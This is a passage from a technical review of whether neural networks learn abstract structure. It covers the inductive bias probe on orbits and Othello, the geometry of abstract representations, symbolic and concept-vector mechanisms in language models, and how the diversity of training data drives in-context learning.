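| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had a separate law for each sample. The formulas show that its predictions were not Newtonian, but they hardly describe five laws. Three of them don't contain the distance. The second formula is practically constant, because no planet in the simulation has more than a thousandth of the sun's mass, which makes the inner cosine almost exactly 1. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers follow no simple rule, which may have happened here.

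The same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it used the oracle's predictions, so the procedure can find the law. But the oracle received the masses directly, while the transformer received only positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the transformer could infer the mass only from the two labelled points supplied for each test system.

Missing masses don't explain all the failures. For our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence had length 1. This cancels out the masses, so only the positions matter, yet the predictions were still poor. The researchers also pretrained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The recovered formula was *m*₁/*e*^*r*, which is also wrong.

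### Moves on a line and games of Othello

Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on the line with up to five positions and on the board game Othello, where the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. They compared five architectures: the transformer and four that process a sequence step by step. After pretraining, at least 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. This table shows the probe scores for the line with five positions and for Othello, first for random starting weights and then for pretrained ones:

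| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

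In the line task, pretraining made every network better at treating inputs with the same position alike. In Othello, it made every network except the transformer better at treating inputs with the same board alike, but it made every network, including the transformer, worse at telling different boards apart.

The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The set of legal moves is most of what matters about a board when a network only has to predict the next move. It is also an abstraction, since many boards share it, though a coarser one than the board.

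A useful probe should predict how well a network learns realistic new tasks. The researchers trained the networks on three questions about Othello boards, such as which player has more pieces, and compared their accuracy with the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB). They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs, and conclude that networks with better probe scores transfer better. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, but all three are negative. The RNN without pretraining has by far the highest ratio, about 23, and the lowest accuracy on the question with the strongest correlation. R-IB alone rises with accuracy, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, so the claim may hold for that half of the probe.

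Pretraining also raised the transformer's accuracy at predicting which player has more pieces from 75% to 96%, while its probe scores stayed the same or fell, which suggests that the probe misses something. The random labels may be the reason. Two boards that differ by a single piece are as likely to get different labels as any other two, so a network that tends to give similar boards similar labels scores lower on D-IB, even though similar boards usually do share a label when the task is to compare piece counts.

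### Does a missing Newtonian bias mean a missing abstraction?

The probe can detect only the structure the researcher specifies, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. A network could fail the test for Newton's law and still have learned that orbits are ellipses. The ellipse, the planet's position and the timing of its motion are enough to predict the rest of the orbit, so a network trained to predict positions gains little from also representing the force.

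A model can also know a law and fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other moments were poor. Newton's law of gravitation was certainly in the models' training text, so they failed to recognize that it applied. The probe measures whether a model uses a structure without being told to, which is a stricter requirement than having learned it. The probe covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

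Fine-tuning might destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment, but they left the pretrained transformer's weights unchanged and fitted a weighted sum of one layer's activations to the true force. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After the whole network was fine-tuned on forces, its predictions had a correlation of 0.05. A weighted sum of the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the pretrained network had computed something closer to the force than its input was.

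Internò and colleagues blame narrow fine-tuning data. In their copy of the dataset, every star has the same mass, and after fine-tuning the network represented speed and distance less clearly. That could explain the bad predictions for our solar system, which has only one star. It explains the strange formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues report that they fine-tuned on systems with varied stars in that experiment. The law that Internò and colleagues recovered was also only approximate. It was 1/*r*² plus a remainder, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/*r*² by the two masses.

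Fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have learned more from pretraining than it did. In a simulation of supernovas, the pretrained networks predicted the explosions badly, and a weighted sum of their activations barely tracked the energy (a correlation of about 0.2). Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the networks about energy. A score after fine-tuning therefore reflects what the model learned from both pretraining and the new examples.

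The transformer's training data were also narrow, since all 20 billion tokens described planets orbiting a star. Newton's law is useful because it also covers cannonballs, tides and comets, none of which were in the data. The experiment is good evidence that a very large amount of one kind of data doesn't guarantee a bias towards the law that generated it. It provides little evidence about broad data, which would have to include motions that an ellipse can't describe.

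### Changing the design instead of the scale

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of the failure in the transformer's design. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random list of numbers, so the network initially has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the original transformer, a weighted sum of the numbers in each bin's list recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of only 0.86. Errors of this size blur a circular orbit into a cloud, which makes the distance to the star hard to compute.

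To find out whether more data would help, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sine waves with different numbers of tokens *D* and bins *V*. The error in the map followed

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and offsetting this takes about 2.2 times as much data. With 7,000 bins, extra data helped less as the dataset approached 100 million tokens, while cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. But using very few bins makes the positions too coarse.

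The researchers then dropped the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse, because small errors build up when the network continues from its own predictions. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this problem, and the new version predicted orbits better than the best binned version at every dataset size tested.

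The improved network still didn't represent forces precisely. What it represented depended on how many past positions it could see:

| Positions visible | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A standard approximation for moving objects explains why two positions favour the force. If **r** is the position, **a** the acceleration and Δ*t* the time between observations, then

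**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)(Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The network can compute them from the two positions it sees, so it only has to learn the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse instead. The ellipse gave better long-range predictions, because an error in one position matters less when there are 99 others.

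This experiment is the clearest case of a change in design succeeding where scale had failed. More orbits would slowly improve the original transformer's map of space, but training for accurate prediction would still favour ellipses over forces. However, limiting the network to two positions builds in part of the answer, because whoever sets that limit already knows that Newton's law needs no more. The simulated world was also simpler, with every star having the same mass. If the masses varied, two positions would not be enough to work out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues measured what the network represented but did not run the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether the network would use the force on a new task.

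Other designs supply more of the physics. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and colleagues in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered his law of gravitation. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and nearly the same transformer but also trained it to output a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Its forecasts improved, although it didn't use these outputs to make them. They also trained networks to predict swinging pendulums from images. When learned equations of motion produced the forecast, the average error over 400 steps fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. But better estimates of a force or an acceleration did not always make long forecasts more reliable.

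The model *JEPA-Anything* (2026) received velocities as well as positions and represented orbits by their frequencies. In one run, the frequency was inversely proportional to the orbit's size raised to the power 1.4991, almost exactly the 1.5 in Kepler's third law. The model found this regularity without labels, but the law again describes the shape and timing of orbits, and Newton still had to infer a force from it.

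### Agents that act and experiment

An agent that chooses its own actions can perform well with a poor model of its world. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested agents that balance poles and swing pendulums using a learned model that predicts the effects of their actions. Some agents earned high rewards even though these predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the other learned parts of one such agent and had it plan with its predictions alone, its reward dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, because the rest of the network had been compensating for the poor model. Across 30 tasks, a multi-task agent's reward had no detectable correlation with the accuracy of its predictions (−0.11).

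Language models have already learned textbook physics and can run experiments. In an example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments in a simulated two-dimensional world and concluded that gravity there falls off as 1/*r*, rather than the familiar 1/*r*². It therefore did more than recite the usual law, although it justified the formula with known mathematics for two dimensions. The orbit transformer, by contrast, started with no knowledge of physics and could not choose what to observe.

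Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that discovery requires mechanisms that a model can reuse, and that researchers should design models around them. *Unsatz* (2026) tested such reuse with nine recent models. One agent investigated a simulated world and wrote a program for it, then a second agent received the program and investigated a related world with the same mechanism. Agents with a program solved the related world in 6 of 35 cases, and agents that started fresh solved it in 4. Claude Fable 5.1 solved none of four without a program and two with one, while GPT-6 Astra solved two either way. Only six of the first investigations had succeeded, so most of the second agents inherited a wrong program, and the results reflect the difficulty of the worlds more than the models' ability to reuse a law once they have it.

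## Abstract structure in a network's internal representations

The orbit transformer predicted forces badly after fine-tuning, but a weighted sum of its internal activations before fine-tuning tracked the true force well. A network can therefore contain information that doesn't appear in its outputs, which is one reason to look for abstractions in the activations themselves.

### Activity as points in a space

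For each input, a layer computes one number per unit, and these numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If the layer has two units, the point lies on a plane, and if it has 4,000, the point lies in a 4,000-dimensional space, where distances and angles are defined the same way.

Suppose that a layer with two units receives pictures of red and blue squares and circles. Here are two ways it might arrange them:

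| Picture | Shared colour code | Separate colour codes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red square | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Blue circle | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Red circle | (3, 2) | (0, 3) |

A researcher trains a simple colour reader on the squares alone, and it learns to output "red" when the first number is above 2. The same rule works for the circles if the network uses the shared code. With separate codes, the first number is 0 for both circles, so the reader labels both blue and does no better than guessing.

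The layer with separate codes still contains the colour of every picture. A reader trained on all four could add the two numbers and classify a picture as red when the sum is above 2, and it would always be right. Testing only whether colour is readable would therefore miss the difference between the separate and shared codes. In the geometric sense, a representation is abstract if it codes a variable the same way whatever else changes, which only the shared code does.

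Neuroscientists call the reader's accuracy on conditions missing from its training "cross-condition generalization performance". Another measure, parallelism, needs no reader. It compares the step from blue to red for squares, **u**₁, with the same step for circles, **u**₂, by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

α = (**u**₁ · **u**₂) / (‖**u**₁‖ ‖**u**₂‖).

With the shared code, both steps are (2, 0), so α is 1. With separate codes, the steps are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles, so α is 0. If the two circles in the shared code swapped positions, α would be −1 and the reader would get both wrong.

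The two measures can give different results. If the circles moved to (5, 2) and (7, 2), the steps would still be parallel, but the reader would classify both circles as red because its threshold would be in the wrong place. Both measures also concern a modest kind of abstraction, since a code for red that works for every shape is reusable structure but not a rule for doing anything.

### How a shared code develops during training

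Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived equations for how α changes as a network learns. Their basic model has two binary variables, such as colour and shape, and a network whose layers only compute weighted sums. The activity then has one part that depends on colour, one that depends on shape and one that depends on the combination of the two. If ν is the strength of the combination part divided by that of the colour part, then

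α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

The shared code in the table has no combination part, so ν is 0 and α is 1. With separate codes, the two parts are equally strong, so ν is 1 and α is 0.

The inputs and the targets (the correct answers used in training) have ratios of their own, ν*ₓ* and ν*ᵧ*. After long training, the network reaches

α(final) = (1 − √(ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ*)) / (1 + √(ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ*)).

Yang, Saxe and Latham call the combination part "noise", though it need not be random. The final code is perfectly abstract if either the inputs or the targets are free of this noise. For example, a network that has to report colour and shape in separate outputs has noise-free targets, so it ends up with a shared colour code even if its inputs had none. If the network instead has to give each picture its own unrelated label, ν*ᵧ* is 1. With ν*ₓ* at ¼, the final α is ⅓, lower than the inputs' α of 0.6.

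An abstract code may come directly from the training labels. In much supervised training, people choose targets that already separate the variables, and the geometry of the network's representations reflects that separation. A language model's next-word targets separate the variables less cleanly, so whether it learns an abstract code depends more on the structure of the text.

The size of the starting weights affects the path to this endpoint. If the inputs and targets together favour the variable over the noise, and α starts below its final value, α first rises above that value and then falls back to it. Smaller starting weights bring the peak closer to 1 and make it last longer. Stopping training at such a peak would give a nearly perfect code, which further training would weaken.

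Depth helps if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. For a network with *L* hidden layers, the last of them reaches

artanh α(final) = (artanh α*ₓ* + *L* artanh α*ᵧ*) / (*L* + 1),

where α*ₓ* and α*ᵧ* are the values for the inputs and targets. With α*ₓ* = 0 and α*ᵧ* = 0.9, one hidden layer gives 0.63 and five give 0.84.

Practical networks also pass the weighted sums through a nonlinear function. For the two kinds of function analysed, in very wide layers, this step never increases a positive α and usually reduces it. With ReLU, a common function that sets negative numbers to zero, noise-free targets no longer guarantee a perfect code, because α reaches 1 only if the inputs' combination part is no stronger than their colour part.

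The theory makes strong simplifying assumptions, such as an output layer that is always at its optimum, but small image networks followed its predictions about starting weights and depth. The researchers also tested Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model, on 18 bilingual concepts, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish translation. Removing the nonlinear function just before the layer they measured raised α for all 18, but readers' accuracy on new cases rose by only about one percentage point on average.

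### Practice with simple rules

If each rule has its own direction in a network's representation space, the network should be able to handle a new combination of familiar rules by adding their directions. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a task that combines three rules. A logic rule such as "both", a sensory rule such as "red" and a motor rule such as "left index finger" together tell the player which button to press and when. There are four rules of each type, which gives 64 combinations.

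People practised four combinations and then got 84% of trials right on the new ones, compared with 88% on the practised ones. Guessing gives 25%. The researchers trained small networks with two hidden layers on simpler tasks and then tested them on all 64 combinations without further training:

| Earlier training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3 |
| Single rules | 31.5 |
| Pairs of rules | 70.6 |
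| Single rules and pairs | 92.2 |

All three kinds of practice raised parallelism. During the combined training, parallelism and accuracy on the full task rose together (*r* = 0.88), and Ito and colleagues conclude that the abstract representations directly helped the networks generalize. But almost anything that improves with training would correlate with accuracy. And adding single rules to the training on pairs raised accuracy by more than 20 points without significantly increasing parallelism, so something else must have contributed.

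The researchers found parallel codes in people's brain scans too. Codes for sensory rules were most parallel in sensory areas, those for logic rules in association areas, and those for motor rules in motor areas. A network with three hidden layers had a similar order from input to output. This resemblance is not very surprising, because both systems have to turn a stimulus into a button press.

This pretraining was narrow, since the researchers designed it around the parts of the final task. A network trained without it, directly on 60 of the 64 combinations, still scored 96% on the remaining four, though it needed about four times as many training examples in total.

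### Roles in a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for abstract variables in Llama3-70B, a pretrained model with 70 billion weights. The model saw two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and had to complete a third. It was right 95% of the time, even though the words were random and it could not rely on familiar word sequences.

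To find out where the model represents a word's role in the pattern, the researchers used pairs of prompts like these:

| Pattern | Example 1 | Example 2 | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | dog cat dog | sun pen sun | ice map | ice |
| ABB | cat dog dog | pen sun sun | map ice | ice |

Both versions of the first example end in "dog", but "dog" has role A in one and role B in the other. The researchers copied activity from the end of an example in the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If that activity represents only the word, nothing should change. If it represents the role, the model should shift towards the answer "map". That shift couldn't come from copying an answer, because "map" is not the right answer to either original prompt.

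Copying the output of certain attention heads did produce this shift. Together with other tests, it led Yang and colleagues to propose three steps:

- In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last word of an example with the earlier ones and represent its role.
- In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the roles in the examples to predict the role of the missing word.
- In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with that role in the unfinished pattern.

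When the researchers disabled the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had this effect only after almost all the heads had been disabled. This is much stronger evidence than finding a readable code, because it shows that the model's answers depended on the heads.

The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this may explain why a language model's reasoning can depend on the subject matter. The copying experiments also used just 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, and the task has only two simple patterns.

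### Concepts in different formats

An abstract representation of a concept such as "opposite" should stay the same when a question changes from English to French or from an open question to multiple choice. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson tested this on two sizes of Llama 3.1 in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025). They scored each attention head by how well the similarity between its outputs for two prompts matched whether the prompts shared a concept. For verbal concepts such as opposites and categories, the best head scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector.

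No head scored above 0.16 for "previous" or "next". The larger model still got 98% of questions right when the order came from a familiar list, such as the days of the week, and 62% when it had to find the item before or after an asterisk in a jumbled row. Opiełka and colleagues connect the lack of a representation for these concepts to the model's performance on letter-string puzzles, where its accuracy fell from 35% with the ordinary alphabet to zero when ten or more letters were out of place.

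That connection is plausible but uncertain. Naming the day after Monday requires recalling a list, while finding the letter after an asterisk requires searching a row, so a system could do both well without a shared representation of "next". The method also can detect only simple linear codes, as the researchers acknowledge.

Even when a concept vector matched the right concept, the model sometimes answered incorrectly. A follow-up by Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared these vectors with function vectors, which come from the attention heads that most affect the answer. To find those heads, the researchers scramble the examples in a prompt, copy in one head's activity from an intact prompt, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

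The two methods picked out almost entirely different heads. In four models from the Llama and Qwen families, their top 20 lists shared between zero and four heads. For the same concept, function vectors from open-ended questions were also nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions, so they represented something more like "opposite, in a multiple-choice question" than "opposite".

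The researchers then gave the models prompts that mixed English opposites with translations into French. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B mostly predicted the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding a vector for "opposite" had these effects, where the numbers are the largest gains in probability, in percentage points:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
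| English, open questions | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open questions | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French questions promoted the start of a French word, and the one from multiple-choice questions promoted a bracket, which is how answers begin in that format. The concept vector promoted "sweet" every time. Overall, concept vectors were more consistent, but function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched.

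Concept vectors also had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the concept. In the 2025 study, adding a concept vector when the model was given a word without examples made the larger model produce the word's opposite only 2% of the time, compared with 58% for a function vector. The model has a fairly abstract representation of "opposite" but seems to rely mainly on a less abstract one when it answers.

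This complicates the evidence for symbolic mechanisms. Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (*r* = 0.82). They changed the words in the task but not its format, so the variables they found may be abstract enough to apply across different words but still depend on the format.

### Features shared across languages

Languages provide a test of abstraction because they express similar meanings with different words. Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active, where features are recurring patterns of activity that researchers extract with a separate tool. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

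Results from open models suggest that size is not the only factor. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 models with text in six languages. For each language, they identified the neurons whose removal noticeably changed a model's output. They then divided the number of neurons that mattered for all six languages by the average number per language that mattered for that language but not for all six. This ratio rose across generations of similarly sized models, such as the 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

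The ratio also rose with the models' ability in several languages. The average correlation within such groups was 0.92, but each group has only a few models. Newer generations also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't show what caused the increase. Sharing also varies between model families. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Gemma models share about 90% of their features between languages, while in Qwen models the proportion rises from layer to layer.

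Some researchers have suggested that language models "think in English" because most of their training text is English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on mixtures of five languages in which English made up between 20% and 90% of the text. They scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the languages:

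*H* = −Σ *pₗ* log *pₗ* / log 5,

where *pₗ* is language *l*'s share of the feature's activity. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one that is equally active in two scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. In every mixture, the scores were highest in the middle layers. A model trained on the other four languages without any English had the same pattern, so the shared features can't simply be English ones.

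The pattern was absent from a four-layer model, which Harrasse and colleagues take as a sign that a model needs a minimum size to develop it. But that model was trained on simple stories, whereas the 12-layer ones were trained on web text, so the difference could come from the data.

### Structure that is present but unused

The usual objection to all such findings is that a researcher can read structure from a network that the network doesn't use. The tool that reads the structure is itself a small trained model, and it may pick up something that has no effect on the network's answers. This objection can be raised against the grouping of grid puzzles by operation in Qwen3.5-27B and against parallelism in general. Concept vectors come close to being an actual example of structure that can be read but isn't used.

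The standard way to test whether a model uses a structure is to change the structure and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Disabling attention heads in the grammar experiment was a simple test of this kind. For features shared across languages, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that removing only the multilingual features for grammar, such as number and tense, reduced classifiers' accuracy to near chance in every language. This shows that the grammatical information was in those features. Changing the features also altered the models' translations in specific ways, which is better evidence that the models use them.

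Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, turned this reply into a measurement. They trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, with one example per prompt. They then averaged the activity at the third word over many ABA prompts (**e**_A) and over many ABB prompts (**e**_B). To change the role in an ABA prompt, they replaced the activity **z** at that word with

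**z** − **e**_A + **e**_B

in every layer. The flip rate is the proportion of prompts for which the network then gives the answer that the other pattern requires.

Some networks scored high but had a low flip rate. In some training sets, half of the vocabulary appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B, as if role A were always an animal and role B always a colour. A prompt might then be "dog red dog, cat blue", where the answer is "cat". Networks trained this way were almost always right on new prompts of the same kind, but their flip rate was near zero, compared with 98% for networks trained on words that could take either role.

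Li and Webb also reversed the roles, as in "red dog red, blue cat", where the answer is "blue". Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those with much larger vocabularies passed. They interpret this as evidence that the larger vocabulary led the networks to learn the rule. But a network could also pass without learning the rule, by checking whether the third word is an animal or a colour and answering with the new word of the same kind. Since "red" is a colour, it would answer "blue".

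The same shortcut would explain a flip rate near zero. Li and Webb measured the flip rate on reversed prompts but calculated **e**_A and **e**_B from ordinary ones. Changing A to B would therefore make the third word less like an animal and more like a colour. "Red" is already a colour, so the answer would stay the same. If the networks worked this way, the intervention detected a shortcut that both accuracy tests had missed.

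Interventions can also miss structures that a network normally uses. Removing one may have no effect because another part of the network takes over. Opiełka and colleagues consider whether concept vectors are themselves a backup that the model rarely needs. The vectors may also help the model detect a concept before other heads act on it, and the experiments so far don't distinguish between these explanations.

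Even if adding a structure has an effect, the network may not normally use that structure. In the 2025 study, concept vectors worked best at ten times their natural strength, which may put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. In that case, the effect shows that later layers can respond to the vector, but it doesn't show how much they usually depend on it.

A successful intervention doesn't identify the whole mechanism. Li and Webb's transformers had symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama3-70B, but they lacked the other two kinds found in that model and applied the rule differently. Simple networks without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%, but how they represent the roles is still unknown.

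## Whether broad data causes the ability

Li and Webb's small transformers learned to represent abstract roles from nothing but ABA and ABB patterns, so a network can acquire some abstract structure without broad data. Breadth may still explain why large pretrained models have so much more of it. The causal argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Varied data share structure.
2. A network that can't store every case predicts such data best by learning the shared structure once.
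3. Gradient training, the usual way of adjusting the weights, finds this structure.
4. What it finds is abstract, so it still applies when the surface details change.
5. The network can therefore use it on tasks that its training data did not contain.

For example, a network with limited capacity does better to learn the 26 pairs of lowercase and capital letters than to store the capitalized form of every English word separately. The pairs also work for words it has never seen.

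Comparing pretrained networks with random ones can't test these steps, because the two differ in too many ways. Researchers have instead trained small networks on artificial data whose variety they could control.

### Do varied data share useful structure?

Highly varied data can still contain nothing that helps a network with new cases. Chan, Santoro and colleagues showed this early on in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), using 1,623 kinds of handwritten character. Their networks saw eight images, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorize each character's label or find a matching image among the eight and copy its label. Copying is an abstract rule because it also works for characters the network has never seen.

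Copying helps only when the sequence already contains the character in question. In "bursty" sequences, that character appeared three times among the eight earlier characters. In the other sequences, all the characters were random, and only about one sequence in 200 contained a match.

In the test for copying, the trained networks received two new characters, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The networks did better when more of their training sequences had been bursty, meaning that the same character recurred within a sequence. They also did better as the number of kinds of character rose from 100 to 1,600 and then, with rotated and mirrored copies, to 12,800. But they needed both many rare characters and repetition within a sequence. Ordinary text has both, since a rare name often recurs throughout one article and then disappears for a long time.

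Most networks that learned either to copy or to recall memorized labels were bad at the other task. A network could do both when the most common character appeared about twice as often as the second most common, three times as often as the third, and so on, which is roughly how word frequencies behave in many languages. Recurrent networks with the same number of weights did not learn to copy from the same data. Variety in the data therefore matters only if it has the right form and the architecture is suitable.

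### Does limited capacity favour the general rule?

In some of Chan and colleagues' runs, copying emerged early and later gave way to memorized labels. This is a problem for the second step of the argument, since pressure to reduce error doesn't favor generalization on its own. If the training data contain a finite list of tasks, a network that has memorized the list will nearly always predict them better than one with a general method, because it can rule out everything that isn't on the list.

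Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many tasks it takes before a transformer generalizes anyway. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. An example of the task consists of eight other numbers, **x**, and an answer

*y* = **w** · **x** + noise.

The transformer sees up to 16 examples of one task in its input and has to predict the answers.

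With one number instead of eight, **w** is just a slope. Suppose that the training data contained only the slopes 1 and 3, and that the new task has slope 5. The first example is *x* = 1, *y* = 5. A memorizing learner checks its two stored slopes, finds that 3 fits better, and will go on using 3 however many examples it sees. The general method, called ridge regression, estimates the slope from the examples themselves:

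slope = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the experiment. One example gives 5 / 1.25 = 4, and ten such examples give 50 / 10.25, or about 4.9.

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks but always trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing learner and failed on new tasks. With tens of thousands, it solved new tasks almost as well as ridge regression, the best possible method here. Since the amount of data didn't change, the improvement came from the variety of tasks.

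They then varied the amount of data while keeping the variety of tasks fixed. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, training on more sequences moved the transformer away from ridge regression and made it worse at new tasks, whereas with 32,768 or more it moved the transformer closer. The threshold between these two effects rose only from about 16,000 to 66,000 tasks when the lists grew from 8 numbers to 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with list length, so the network doesn't need a dense sample of that space.

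Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between error and complexity. They treat a transformer's predictions as a mixture of the two strategies, in which the log of the odds in favour of memorizing is

η = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − *C*.

Here *N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing strategy's error is, and *C* is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs, so a longer list of tasks means a larger penalty. After they fitted three constants (α, γ and one inside *C*), the formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs, with an average *R*² of 0.97 for regression.

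Early in training *N* is small, the penalty dominates, and the network uses the simpler, general strategy. Later the first term can overtake the penalty, and the network shifts to memorizing. The shift comes at

*N** = (*C* / (γΔ*L*))^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would delay the shift fourfold. More tasks also make Δ*L* smaller, which delays it further.

The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues concluded that longer training there only makes the network more general, and they saw no reversal when they trained a small transformer for two million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift towards memorizing even with very varied tasks, at least in their simplest setting, where the network estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They argue that variety postpones memorization, possibly forever if there are so many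 tasks that memorizing and generalizing give nearly the same answers. Their account seems the better description because their formula fits so well in all three of their settings. Two million steps may also have been too few to decide the matter.

The evidence supports a role for limited capacity. Wider transformers memorized more in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments. The small transformer that Raventós and colleagues tested switched to the general method between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, about an eighth of the number their larger one needed. If this pattern holds more widely, a bigger network needs more varied data to generalize as well. Pushing the weights towards zero during training also reduced the number of tasks needed, but it made the network's predictions worse.

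### Can gradient training find the structure?

A network can fail to learn structure that is present in its data. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies this with the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar simple enough to analyze mathematically. The grammar starts from a class, such as "picture of a dog", and replaces it with a group of large features. It then replaces each large feature with a group of smaller ones, and so on down to a string of symbols. Each feature has several interchangeable versions, called synonyms, and the grammar picks one at random. The network receives only the final string and has to predict the class.

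Here is a small made-up grammar with two classes, two levels and two synonyms for everything:

| Symbol | Becomes either | Or |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | A B | C A |
| Class 2 | B C | C B |
| A | x y | z z |
| B | y x | x z |
| C | y y | z x |

For example, class 1 can become A B and then "zzyx". Each of the two classes has eight possible strings. A learner could memorize all 16, or it could discover that "xy" and "zz" are two ways of writing A, which would halve the length of the problem.

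It can discover this by counting. These are the numbers of strings in each class that begin with a given pair:

| First pair | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| xy | 2 | 0 |
| zz | 2 | 0 |
| yx | 0 | 2 |
| xz | 0 | 2 |
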